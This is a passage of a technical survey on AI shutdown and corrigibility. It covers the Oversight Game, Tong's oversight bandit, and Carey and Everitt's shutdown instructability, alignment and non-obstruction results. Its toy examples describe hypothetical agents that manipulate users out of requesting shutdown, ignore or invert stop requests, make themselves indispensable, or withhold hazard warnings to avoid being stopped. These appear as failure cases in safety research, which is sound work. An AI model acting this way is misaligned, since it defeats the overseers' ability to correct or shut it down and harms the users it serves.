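Asking the human usually lowers her utility somewhat. In the worked case with a perfect human, the robot would stop deferring if each request lowered it by more than 0.2. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes this loss in a game with many steps. At each step, a pretrained system, kept unchanged, proposes an action. An agent chooses between "play" and "ask" while the human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and she oversees.

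Their main theorem concerns a switch from asking to playing in one state. Under two conditions, if the switch does not make the agent worse off, it does not make the human worse off either. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that the value of the game to each player is the sum of a shared function Φ, the potential, and a private term that the player's own policy cannot affect:

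V^AI = Φ + (a term that depends only on the human's policy)

V^H = Φ + (a term that depends only on the agent's policy)

The second is the "ask-burden" assumption that the human's private term does not fall when the agent asks less. Switching to asking less leaves the agent's private term unchanged, so if the agent is no worse off, Φ has not fallen. The human's private term has not fallen either, so her total has not fallen.

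Giving the two players the same reward is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the theorem trivial, because anything that benefits the agent then benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove a version for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a shared reward at every step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, which is a weak guarantee in a game where reaching the goal is worth 10.

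A second theorem applies when the players share a reward that penalises asking, overseeing and unsafe actions, and at least one safe pair of policies exists. A safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is then stable, meaning that neither player can reduce that cost without making the pair unsafe. A third theorem limits the loss in task performance to ε/(1 − γ) if each correction loses at most ε.

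The second theorem does not rule out unsafe equilibria. In one test, the penalties were 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. In a single decision where the proposed action is unsafe, if the agent plays and the human trusts, both get −50. If only the agent switches to asking, or only the human switches to overseeing, the action still goes ahead and both get −50.1. Neither gains by switching alone, so playing and trusting is an equilibrium, although asking and overseeing together would give both −0.2.

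The trained players avoided this trap. In a gridworld where lava blocked the routes the original system had learned, the agent learned to ask and a simulated human learned to oversee near the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models on 144 tool-use scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations. One of the models played the human, so the experiment does not show how real overseers would respond.

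### Warnings that the human does not act on

In the Oversight Game, both players know the rewards and the state of the world. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), by contrast, only the human knows her reward function, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is hazardous. A contextual bandit is a series of decisions in which one round's action does not change the situation in the next.

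In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot can see that the shelf is damaged, but the operator cannot and puts the probability of damage at q = 0.3. A request for oversight carries a penalty of 100. If the operator ignores what a request implies about the shelf, she calculates an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

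The robot and the operator would do better if they agreed that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged and that the operator then stops it. Tong's main result for a single round compares these two cases. Let b be the probability the robot assigns to the operator being someone a collapse would hurt, and assume that the other type of operator never prefers shutdown.

- With the agreed rule, asking is worthwhile if b > 100/840 ≈ 0.12, whatever q is.
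- If the operator ignores what the request implies, the robot should ask only if b > 0.12 and also q > 430/1270 ≈ 0.34.

In the region between these conditions, the AI knows that harm is coming and that shutdown would prevent it, but neither player acts. The example falls in this region because b is 0.5 and q is 0.3. The agreed rule would gain an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 across sound and damaged shelves.

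Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from the accidents. The robot can also ask even when it expects her to ignore the request, so that she will believe the warning in the next round. Tong proves that if b exceeds the first threshold divided by γ, always asking about a damaged shelf is better than never asking, but does not compare always asking with letting her learn from accidents. The results assume a shared reward, two possible types for each player and independent beliefs about those types.

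### Deference as a consequence of belief

In off-switch games, corrigibility is a property of an agent together with its beliefs about a particular human. When the agent stops deferring, only its probabilities have changed, not its goal. Utility indifference and Thornley's neutrality do not depend in this way on who the agent thinks is right.

One clear advantage of this dependence is that it gives deferential agents a reason to maintain the switch. In the worked case with a perfect human, a robot can expect at most 0.6 with a broken switch and 0.8 with a working one. It would therefore give up almost 0.2 to repair the wiring, whereas a compensated or neutral agent would give up nothing. The designers also don't need to know the human's utility function, provided that she acts on it reliably and the robot's model allows for it.

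However, the agent stops deferring if it comes to trust its own judgement more than the human's, whether or not that trust is justified. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, a CIRL agent shuts down when it should, but one of these conditions is that the agent already knows the human's values.

The basic game also leaves out two parts of the shutdown problem, obedience and manipulation. Once the robot has decided to wait, pressing the switch always shuts it down, so the game tests only whether the robot leaves the switch alone. Manipulation never arises because the robot cannot influence what the human wants or knows. In the chatbot example, uncertainty about the user's values would not break the tie between honest obedience and the two reversals that cancel out. Designers who want obedience in its own right have to add it to the agent's goals, for example by ranking separate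 safety rewards above the task, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes.

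## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

The off-switch game takes obedience for granted and leaves out manipulation. Carey and Everitt proposed a definition that covers both. They call a policy π shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions in a shutdown problem:

- It is obedient: P^π(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.
- It ensures vigilance: P^π(C=0) = 1, where C is 0 if the human requests shutdown whenever she needs to and 1 if she does not.
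- It is cautious: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Any policy that meets all three is beneficial (E^π[U] ≥ 0), but a policy that meets only two of them can do harm.

### Obedience

In the chatbot example, do(H=0) makes the user ask for shutdown whatever her values are and whatever the chatbot has done. An obedient chatbot then closes. A chatbot that never manipulates its user but ignores shutdown requests is not obedient. It still meets the vigilance and caution conditions, because users who dislike the conversation do ask it to stop, and closing it would harm nobody. This disobedient chatbot's expected utility is 0 when half of users value the conversation, and would be ¼ × 1 − ¾ × 1 = −½ if only a quarter did.

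Since S=0 covers subagents too, the building-site agent that writes software to ignore the shutdown command is disobedient even if it halts itself. The request also has to reach the agent. If worn wiring loses one request in ten and the agent has no other way of receiving them, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is 0.9, and the agent fails the condition even though it did not damage the wire. Unlike a compensated or neutral agent, an obedient one therefore has to make sure that somebody repairs the wire. Carey and Everitt regard obedience as covering the informal criteria on repair, subagents and assisting with shutdown. They do not require the agent to cooperate, however, since a policy is also obedient if the command cuts the power directly.

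The formula uses an intervention because a condition on observed requests would be too easy to meet. Carey and Everitt define such a condition for comparison, P^π(S≠0, H=0) = 0, which means that the human never makes a shutdown request that fails. A policy that meets this condition, ensures vigilance and is cautious is weakly shutdown instructable. An agent can meet the weaker form of obedience by preventing all requests, for example by hiding the stop command. If some users needed to ask, this agent would violate the vigilance condition. But if every user values the conversation, nobody asks an honest chatbot to stop, so even a chatbot with no stop function is weakly shutdown instructable. It fails the full definition because it would continue under do(H=0).

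The weak form also admits an agent that responds to the usual reason for a request and ignores the request itself. Suppose a chatbot can read its user's values directly, doesn't manipulate her, and closes if she dislikes the conversation, whatever she types. Users ask it to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation, so it shuts down every time they actually ask. Under do(H=0), however, every user asks, including the half who like the conversation. The chatbot continues for that half, so the probability of shutdown is ½. A user who liked the conversation but wanted to stop for some other reason could not shut the chatbot down.

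### Vigilance

The human is vigilant if

E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ H = 0,

where pa^H is the information available to her when she decides whether to make a request. The left side compares her expected utility under the agent's policy with what she would get if something forced the system to shut down. Vigilance fails only if she makes no request although, on her information, shutdown would be better.

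The chatbot that manipulates its user and then obeys fails only the vigilance condition. A user who dislikes the conversation doesn't ask it to stop, so she gets a utility of −1 when shutdown would have given her 0. This happens to half of all users, so P(C=0) is ½. The chatbot is obedient because it would close on request, and cautious because closing it would harm nobody, but its expected utility is −½.

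More surprisingly, the chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks ensures vigilance. A user who dislikes the conversation fails to ask for shutdown, but the chatbot closes anyway, so a request would have gained her nothing. This chatbot fails only the obedience condition. The result follows from using E^π, which depends on everything the agent has done and will do under its actual policy.

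Two people who have seen the same things can therefore differ in vigilance. Suppose two users have had the same pleasant conversation so far with different chatbots. Finishing the conversation is worth 1 to each user, but one chatbot will end by selling its user a useless subscription that costs her 3, so continuing is worth −2 to her. If neither user has any warning of the sale and both let the conversation continue, only the user with the honest chatbot is vigilant. Carey and Everitt note that a human who knows more about the agent's future policy can be vigilant with fewer requests.

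Vigilance is thus a fact about the human, but the agent's policy has to bring it about. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writes that safety is guaranteed when the system is obedient and cautious "while the overseer is vigilant". An agent can help by telling the human what she needs to know and by not distorting her judgement. It can also change its own plans so that she doesn't need to make a request. For instance, if a user has fallen asleep, the chatbot can still ensure vigilance by closing itself or by doing only what is good for her. If the human is sufficiently inattentive, an agent may have to adjust nearly all its plans in this way, because vigilance must hold with probability one.

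Vigilance depends on what the human knows, so the standard is more lenient than it may appear. In Tong's warehouse example, the operator puts the chance of a damaged shelf at 0.3, so letting the robot grab the item is worth 49 to her. The robot can see the damage, but if it never warns her, she is vigilant when she lets it proceed, even if the shelf is about to collapse. If the chance of damage were 0.4, the value would be −78, and she would have to stop every grab to be vigilant. If the chance is 0.3 but the robot warns her about each damaged shelf and she ignores the warnings, the same shelves collapse as when it never warned her. She is no longer vigilant, though, because the grab is worth −840 to her once she has been warned.

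This example qualifies Carey and Everitt's claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The silent robot withholds information about a danger and so avoids being stopped, yet it meets all three conditions as long as it would halt on command and halting is harmless. Vigilance rules out such concealment only if the concealment makes continuing worse than shutdown on average, given what the human can observe.

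Vigilance also permits unnecessary requests. A human who always asks for shutdown is vigilant, because H = 0 in every case, although an obedient agent will then never do anything for her. The definition even lets an agent provoke requests, so a chatbot that bored every user into leaving would meet it. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem also allows this, but the formal requirements of Soares and colleagues do not.

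The informal criteria of 2015 prohibit attempts to manipulate or deceive, but they don't require that the human end up giving the right instruction. In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), Carey argued that vigilance is the better target. He wrote that anyone who relies on a ban on manipulation still has to show that a non-manipulative agent will leave the human able to give adequate instructions. The subscription example supports him, because a chatbot can keep quiet about a sale without affecting the user's judgement. However, his approach makes the agent answerable for human failings it did not cause, so even a perfectly candid agent can fail the test if its overseer doesn't listen.

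Obedience and vigilance also rule out delay. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a policy does not resist shutdown if it ends up in a shutdown state it cannot leave. The paper acknowledges that an agent could meet this definition after resisting for a while or improperly influencing the decision to shut it down. Shutdown instructability excludes such behavior when applied separately at each moment, because the agent must respond to the request the human makes at that moment.

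### Caution

An agent can be obedient, ensure vigilance and still do harm by making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot uses its first decision to get the user to move all her documents into it without keeping copies. Continuing the conversation is then worth −2 to her because it wastes her time, but shutdown is worth −10 because she would lose the documents. A vigilant user therefore never asks the chatbot to stop, although it would close at once if she did. She ends up at −2, whereas without the chatbot she would have been at 0.

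Carey and Everitt added caution to close this loophole. The condition, E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, requires the user's expected utility to be non-negative if the system were forced to shut down after the agent had carried out the earlier part of its policy. For the chatbot that holds the documents, this expected utility is −10. If the chatbot returned the documents on closing, shutdown would be worth 0, and a vigilant user would ask for it. In the original example, every policy is cautious because shutdown always gives the user 0.

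The condition also covers harm that begins only when the agent stops. In a comment on Akash's post, Carey gives the example of an agent juggling dynamite, which may do no harm while it continues but would cause a disaster if it were suddenly shut down. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and they would like shutdown to include a responsible return of control to the user. Whether a network controller meets the caution condition may therefore depend on whether it hands control to human operators before it switches off.

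Caution excludes some agents that do more good than harm. If the chatbot with the documents were worth 5 to its user while it ran, she would be better off having it, yet it would still fail the caution condition. The argument for excluding it is that her power to switch it off no longer protects her. Even if its service deteriorated from 5 to −9, she would still prefer to keep it running.

The condition is weaker than Carey and Everitt's description of it. They say a cautious agent "can always be shut down without disutility", but their formula requires this only on average. If shutdown is worth 2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, the agent counts as cautious because the average is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. The result also depends on which situation is assigned a value of zero. A company that has relied on an agent for ten years might assign zero to its present position or to its position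 before it had the agent, and that choice could determine whether the same shutdown meets the condition.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates the three conditions for a partially observed off-switch game, treating the agent's message and proposed action as part of the human's information. Caution becomes the requirement that immediate shutdown has non-negative expected value over the possible starting states. This value depends on the agent's starting situation and not on its policy, so the requirement cannot rule out an agent whose first actions make it indispensable. Caution was introduced to rule out such agents.

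| Chatbot policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not manipulate, then obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then obey | Yes | No | Yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite of the request | No | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Do not manipulate, then continue regardless | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Do not manipulate, then shut down regardless | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
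| Take the user's documents, then obey | Yes | Yes | No | −2 |

### Why an instructable policy is beneficial

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy π has E^π[U] ≥ 0. They first show that the human does at least as well as she would under forced shutdown, then use caution to show that forced shutdown is not harmful. All expectations below are under π.

1. Divide the information that the human might have into two groups. Group A contains every possible pa for which E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa], so that shutdown would be better for her. Group B contains the rest.
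2. If pa is in A, vigilance implies that she requests shutdown.
3. Obedience implies that the system then shuts down. The condition concerns do(H=0), but setting H to 0 when it is already 0 changes nothing, so the condition applies to her actual request.
4. Forcing a system to shut down makes no difference if it shuts down anyway. In A, therefore, E[U | pa] = E[U_{S=0} | pa].
5. In B, E[U | pa] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | pa], because otherwise pa would belong to A.
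6. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them up gives

E[U] = Σ_A P(pa) E[U | pa] + Σ_B P(pa) E[U | pa]
   ≥ Σ_A P(pa) E[U_{S=0} | pa] + Σ_B P(pa) E[U_{S=0} | pa]
   = E[U_{S=0}].

7. Caution states that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The equality in step 4 contradicts the definition of A, so A must be empty for an instructable policy. This means that, given the human's information, forced shutdown would never be better than what the agent is going to do.

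The argument fails at a different step for each harmful chatbot. It fails at step 2 for the chatbot that manipulates and then obeys, because users in A do not make the required request. It fails at step 3 for the chatbot that continues regardless, which receives the request but does not shut down. For the chatbot with the documents, the argument holds through step 6, since −2 is greater than −10, but fails at step 7.

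The proof does not depend on why the agent behaves as it does. The agent could be indifferent to requests, uncertain about human values, or hostile to its user and waiting for a better opportunity, provided that its whole policy meets the conditions. It also need not maximise a utility function or have accurate beliefs, whereas the theorems about compensated agents and off-switch games assume an agent that maximises some expected utility and derive its choices from that. The proof assumes nothing about the human's rationality beyond vigilance, so she may ask for shutdown out of habit or superstition as long as she asks when she needs to. However, it does use her true utility function, which limits how far anyone can check the conditions in practice.

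The guarantee is correspondingly modest, since it only sets a lower limit of zero on average utility, which an agent attains by always shutting down. Individual outcomes can still be very bad. The silent warehouse robot's operator gains 49 on average, but some of her shelves collapse. Carey and Everitt assume that U already includes any aversion to such risks.

The converse of the theorem is false, because the chatbot that reverses its user's requests has an expected utility of ½ but is not instructable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues more generally that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, since an assistant can remain responsive to human intervention and still produce bad outcomes. Carey and Everitt's theorem avoids this problem because it also requires vigilance and caution, which constrain the human's judgement and the effects of shutdown.

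The proof requires obedience only for requests that the human actually makes, so weakly instructable policies are beneficial too. That includes the chatbot that reads its user's values and ignores what she types. Full obedience benefits the user more only if she might make requests that she does not make now, for example after changing her mind.

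## How instructability, shutdown alignment and non-obstruction imply one another

Carey and Everitt compare shutdown instructability with two related properties. A shutdown-aligned agent stops whenever stopping is better for the user, whether or not she asks it to. A non-obstructive agent leaves her no worse off than shutdown would, even if her goals had been different. The comparison shows why obedience matters for an agent that already does what its user wants.

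### Shutdown alignment

Carey and Everitt see the need for constant supervision as a drawback of instructability, because overseers sleep and have other work to do. They therefore define a property for agents that act on a person's values without waiting for instructions. A policy π is shutdown aligned if, for every pa^H that has positive probability,

E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ P^π(S=0 | pa^H) = 1.

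The condition on the left also appears in the definition of vigilance. When it holds, vigilance requires the human to make a request, whereas alignment requires the system to shut down. An aligned agent may also shut down more often than it needs to.

The formula has a simpler equivalent. As in the proof that instructable policies are beneficial, forcing a system to shut down gains nothing where it would shut down anyway. A policy is therefore aligned exactly when

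E^π[U | pa^H] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H]

for every pa^H that can occur.

Every aligned policy therefore ensures vigilance, however inattentive the human is. Vigilance requires a shutdown request only when shutdown would be better than what the agent is going to do, which is never the case under an aligned policy.

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is aligned. Vigilance ensures that the human requests shutdown when it is necessary, and obedience ensures that the agent then shuts down. The proof does not use caution. Together with the previous point, this means that a policy is shutdown instructable exactly when it is aligned, obedient and cautious.

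They also prove that an aligned and cautious policy is beneficial, using the same averaging as for instructable policies. The chatbot that takes its user's documents shows why the proof has to assume caution. It is aligned, because continuing is worth −2 to her and shutdown −10, but she would have been better off without it.

The chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks, is aligned too. The two reversals cancel out, so it closes exactly when she dislikes the conversation.

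An honest agent can also be aligned and disobedient if it knows more than the human. In Tong's warehouse example, a vigilant operator who thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a shelf is damaged stops every grab. A robot that can see the damage might ignore her and grab items only from undamaged shelves, which is worth 0.6 × 430 = 258 to her. The robot is aligned and cautious, but it disobeys 60% of her requests.

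### When an aligned agent has to follow instructions

Carey and Everitt give four conditions under which an aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable, so that the agent obeys every request that actually occurs:

- No indiscriminate shutdown: the system does not shut down in every case, so P^π(S=0) ≠ 1.
- Control of shutdown: the agent's second decision settles whether the system shuts down, so P^π(D2=S) = 1.
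- Uncertainty: if the human requests shutdown or is not vigilant, the agent's observations leave open the possibility that shutdown is the better option.
- Caution, as in the definition of instructability.

Suppose an agent under these conditions ignores a request, or continues when the human should have made one. Because the agent is uncertain, it could have made the same observations in a case where shutdown was better. Its decision depends only on what it observes, so it would have decided to continue in that case too. Because its decision determines whether the system shuts down, the system would have kept running, which an aligned system would not do. The agent must therefore follow the requests it receives and ensure vigilance. Together with caution, these properties satisfy the definition.

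Without uncertainty, the argument fails for the chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. After the manipulation, the chatbot knows that a request to stop means she enjoys the conversation, so it can continue without any risk of harming her.

An agent that does not control shutdown can be aligned because of something other than its own decisions. For example, a chatbot might always decide to continue, while a separate monitor closes the window when it detects that the user dislikes the conversation. The system as a whole is aligned. But if a user who enjoys the conversation mistakenly asks the chatbot to stop, it keeps running, even if it cannot tell whether the user enjoys the conversation.

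If caution is not required, the chatbot with the documents is a counterexample, since it is aligned but not weakly instructable. The implication still holds without the ban on indiscriminate shutdown. A cautious system that always shuts down is weakly instructable anyway, because it cannot ignore an actual request and gives the human no reason to make one.

The uncertainty condition is harder to state formally than in words. The argument works if "better" means better than letting the system continue, both in this condition and in the definition of alignment. The condition must also apply separately to each observation the agent might make. The published formula instead requires a positive probability that E[U | Pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | Pa^H]. If these expectations are taken under the agent's own policy, as in the definition of alignment, that probability is zero for every aligned policy. The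 condition can then hold only if the human is always vigilant and never requests shutdown. On that reading, the theorem is true but doesn't establish anything about how an aligned agent responds to shutdown requests.

Even on the more useful reading, the theorem covers only requests that users actually make. A chatbot with no stop function therefore meets all four conditions if its users are all content and never ask it to stop.

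### Non-obstruction over a set of goals

Carey and Everitt suggest testing whether a human is in control by asking what would happen if she changed her mind. They take the idea from Alex Turner, who in 2020 proposed non-obstruction as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems.

Turner's model is a game in which a person first decides whether to switch an AI on. For each goal P in some set, pol(P) is the policy she would follow if P were her goal. This function reflects her real abilities, including any tendency to make mistakes or fall for tricks. Let V_P(on) and V_P(off) be the payoffs she can expect by following pol(P) with the AI switched on and with it left off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to the set if

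V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in the set.

In Turner's small example, the person can choose between doughnuts and dogs if she leaves the AI off. If she switches it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, doughnuts and dogs, and she has no further say. An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs anyone who would prefer one of the other two, and always choosing doughnuts or always choosing dogs would also obstruct somebody. The AI cannot match its choice to a goal it does not know, but the person's own behaviour depends on her goal. The AI can therefore avoid obstructing many different goals by leaving her in control.

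Turner regarded corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction and accepted that an AI could have either property without the other. An AI could hide somewhere, pay people back for the energy it uses and eventually destroy itself. Nobody could correct it, but it would not obstruct anyone. Conversely, an AI that never resisted correction could still obstruct people by acting too fast for them to intervene. In a comment on Turner's proposal, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt set out to test that conjecture.

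### Non-obstruction in a shutdown problem

In their version, a change of mind consists of two interventions on the shutdown problem. The intervention g^U replaces the human's utility function, and g^H replaces the rule she uses to decide whether to request shutdown. For example, g^U might turn a user who enjoys the conversation into one who dislikes it, and g^H might make her ask the chatbot to stop. Neither intervention changes the agent's policy.

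A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such pairs if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them:

E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}].

The inequality must allow ties for Carey and Everitt's equivalence theorem to hold. A system that always shuts down is obedient and ensures vigilance, but it always does exactly as well as forced shutdown, so it would be a counterexample if the inequality were strict. Some text versions of the paper show a strict sign here, but Carey's thesis, which reprints the paper, has ≥. The proofs in the thesis also fit the non-strict reading, because they prove that a policy is obstructive by showing that E^π[U] < E^π[U_{S=0}].

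Turner compares switching the AI on with leaving it off, whereas Carey and Everitt's causal version compares the agent's policy with forced shutdown after the agent has made its first decision. The chatbot with the documents leaves its user worse off than if she had never switched it on, so it is obstructive under Turner's definition. But shutting it down now would leave her even worse off, so it weakly outperforms shutdown. Agents that make themselves indispensable in this way therefore don't count as obstructive under the causal version.

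The two versions also treat the human differently. Turner's function pol ties her behaviour to her goal, and she can respond to the AI in any way the game allows. In a shutdown problem, she can only request shutdown or not. However, Carey and Everitt can pair any change in her values with any change in her requests. For example, she might come to dislike the conversation but say nothing, or start asking the chatbot to stop for no reason. Under some of these combinations, even a perfectly obedient agent would count as obstructive, so their theorem restricts which ones are allowed.

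### Why non-obstruction requires obedience and vigilance

A pair of changes preserves vigilance under π if the human is still vigilant afterwards in every case where she was vigilant before. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance.

The forward direction reuses the proof that instructable policies are beneficial. The proof starts with an obedient policy that ensures vigilance, then applies any change that preserves vigilance.

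1. The human is still vigilant, by the definition of the change.
2. The agent is still obedient. The intervention do(H=0) overrides whatever new rule the human uses for her requests, and her utility lies downstream of shutdown, so changing it cannot affect whether the system shuts down. (The last line of the published derivation gives the probability of shutdown as 0, which must be a slip for 1.)
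3. The earlier proof, up to the step that uses caution, then gives E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}].

The converse takes a policy that lacks one of the two properties and constructs a change of mind that makes it obstructive.

Suppose first that the policy does not ensure vigilance. Carey and Everitt change only the human's utility, not her behaviour, so that she loses a large amount α whenever shutdown would have been better on her information and the system keeps running. This does not affect whether she is vigilant, because she needs to ask for shutdown in the same cases as before and still asks in the same ones. For example, suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy the conversation, and a tenth of the others cannot find the stop button. The conversation is worth 1 to the first half and −1 to the 5% of users who cannot stop it, so the average is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, which is better than shutdown, worth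 0. If those 5% each lose α instead, the average is 0.5 − 0.05α, which is worse than shutdown once α exceeds 10.

Now suppose that the policy ensures vigilance but is not obedient. Then there is some information on which the human could request shutdown and not get it. The constructed change makes her request shutdown whenever she has that information, and makes her lose α whenever the system keeps running after a request. In the earlier example of the chatbot with no stop function and only contented users, suppose that the one user in a hundred who has just looked at the clock now asks it to stop, and loses α instead of gaining 1 when it ignores her. The average falls from 1 to 0.99 − 0.01α, which is worse than shutdown once α exceeds 99. The change preserves vigilance because the users who look at the clock do ask, and the others still have no reason to.

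Because α has no upper limit, the theorem does not hold if there are even rare failures. Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy the conversation and the other half ask it to stop. If it ignores one request in a million, it is obstructive for people who would lose more than a million from being ignored. Carey and Everitt use this to justify requiring obedience and vigilance with probability one. Turner's version is less strict, because the set of goals can exclude such extreme values and Turner was willing to allow a small loss.

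The theorem confirms part of Dennis's conjecture. An agent that is non-obstructive across all of these changes must be obedient and ensure vigilance, but it need not be cautious, so it need not be shutdown instructable. The chatbot with the documents is non-obstructive in this sense but still leaves its user at −2. The conjecture fails altogether for a short list of changes. For example, if the only possible users are people who enjoy the conversation, a chatbot with no stop function obstructs none of them.

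### An aligned agent that obstructs

The chatbot that manipulates and inverts is aligned, but Carey and Everitt show that it is obstructive. In their counterexample, the user's requests stay the same but she now simply wants the chatbot to obey her. One way to write this is U = s(2h − 1), so that a conversation that continues is worth 1 if she wanted it to continue and −1 if she asked it to stop. The chatbot still does the opposite of what she asks:

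- If h = 1, it shuts down and she gets 0.
- If h = 0, it continues and she gets −1.

Each happens half the time, so her expected utility is −½, whereas forced shutdown would give her 0. (Carey and Everitt report −1 for their version, which is also less than she would get from shutdown.) The change preserves vigilance because when h = 0 she has made the request, and when h = 1 the chatbot closes anyway, so asking would gain her nothing.

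Before the change, the manipulative chatbot and the honest, obedient one were each worth ½ to the user. After the change, the honest chatbot is still worth ½, because it continues for the half of users who want it to and closes for the others. The manipulative chatbot had worked out what its user valued and acted on that, so when her values changed, her requests could not redirect it.

Carey and Everitt consider whether alignment might guarantee non-obstruction over some other class of changes. Every instructable policy is aligned, so any such guarantee would also hold for instructable policies.

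### Changes of mind that nobody reports

The theorem depends heavily on its restriction to changes that preserve vigilance. Suppose a user of the honest, obedient chatbot stops enjoying the conversation but does not ask it to stop. Her utility is now −1, and shutdown would give her 0. The theorem does not cover this case because she was vigilant before the change and is not vigilant after it.

Without the restriction, no useful agent could pass. For any policy under which the system sometimes keeps running, we can leave the human's requests unchanged and give her a utility of −1 whenever it runs and 0 whenever it does not. Forced shutdown is then better than the policy, so only a system that always shut down, regardless of what the human did, would be non-obstructive. Turner faced the same difficulty because every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, and set such goals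 aside as silly. Carey and Everitt allow this goal, and an obedient agent passes their test if the human who acquires it also asks for shutdown.

The theorem thus protects a human who changes her mind, notices that she now needs to intervene, and does so, but not one who adapts to an agent's behaviour and stops questioning it. Whether that is a reasonable division of responsibility depends on how much the agent contributed to her silence. In the model, an agent that talks its user out of asking fails the vigilance condition under her original values. But if she has no reason to ask now, an agent can make her less likely to speak up after a future change of mind without violating the theorem's conditions.

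Non-obstruction also does not require an agent to keep the human informed. In the warehouse example, suppose the robot never warns its operator about damage, the chance of a damaged shelf is 0.3, and a collapse is now worth −2,000 to her instead of −840. Letting the robot proceed is then worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 2,000 = −299, so a vigilant operator stops every grab and gets 0. The silent robot has not obstructed her, since shutdown would also have given her 0. If it had warned her about each damaged shelf, she could have stopped only those grabs and gained 0.7 × 430 = 301.

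The table collects the implications, with non-obstruction in its causal form and over all changes that preserve vigilance.

| Claim | Extra conditions | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Instructability implies alignment | None | The converse fails: the chatbot that manipulates and inverts is aligned but disobedient |
| Alignment implies ensured vigilance | None | The converse fails: an honest chatbot that ignores all requests ensures vigilance but is not aligned |
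| Alignment implies benefit | Caution | Without caution: the chatbot with the documents, at −2 |
| Alignment implies weak instructability | Uncertainty, control of shutdown and caution, with "better" meaning better than continuing | Without uncertainty: the chatbot that manipulates and inverts |
| Obedience and ensured vigilance are equivalent to non-obstruction | None | Over unrestricted changes: an obedient chatbot obstructs a user who silently stops enjoying the conversation |
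| Non-obstruction implies instructability | Caution | Without caution: the chatbot with the documents |
| Alignment implies non-obstruction | Obedience | Without obedience: the chatbot that manipulates and inverts, with a user who wants it to obey her |
| Weak instructability implies non-obstruction | Full obedience | Without full obedience: a chatbot with no stop function whose users are all contented |

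## Whether indifferent and value-learning agents are shutdown instructable

Carey and Everitt used their definition of shutdown instructability to test three older designs: utility indifference, causal indifference and CIRL. None meets the definition in every shutdown problem. For each design, they proved that it meets the definition, or comes close, under certain assumptions, and gave examples in which it harms the human.

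### What the two kinds of indifference require

Both results on indifference use the same shutdown utility U_S, which is −k if the system keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. In each result, the design works for some sufficiently large k if the following assumptions hold.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first decision that is best given no request keeps the human vigilant | Every optimal policy keeps the human vigilant, once k is large enough |
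| Ability to obey | After every such first decision, the agent can still obey the requests that occur | At least one policy is obedient |
| Requests | Under every policy, the human may or may not request shutdown | No assumption |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious, once k is large enough |
| Result | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable |

A utility-indifferent agent makes its first decision as if no request will come, so the assumptions about vigilance and caution supply two of the three conditions directly. The penalty k then has to make the agent obey at its second decision. Let ζ be the largest absolute value of E[U_N | H=1] under any policy. In the proof, k exceeds 2ζ / P(S≠0, H=0) for every policy that sometimes ignores a request. If ζ is 10 and a policy ignores a request with probability 0.01, for example, k has to exceed 2,000.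 The model contains only finitely many policies, so some finite k is large enough for all of them. (The last line of the published algorithm has U_N where it needs U_S, which would make the agent carry on with its task after a request.)

The second assumption excludes agents like the one on the building site. At that agent's first decision, the compensating term cancels the penalty, and the agent gives up its ability to obey.

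Even with all four assumptions, the result is only weak instructability. The agent averages its score over requests that occur, so the score does not depend on how it would respond to a request that never occurs.

A causally indifferent agent maximises

E[U_N | do(H=1)] − k P(S≠0 | do(H=0)),

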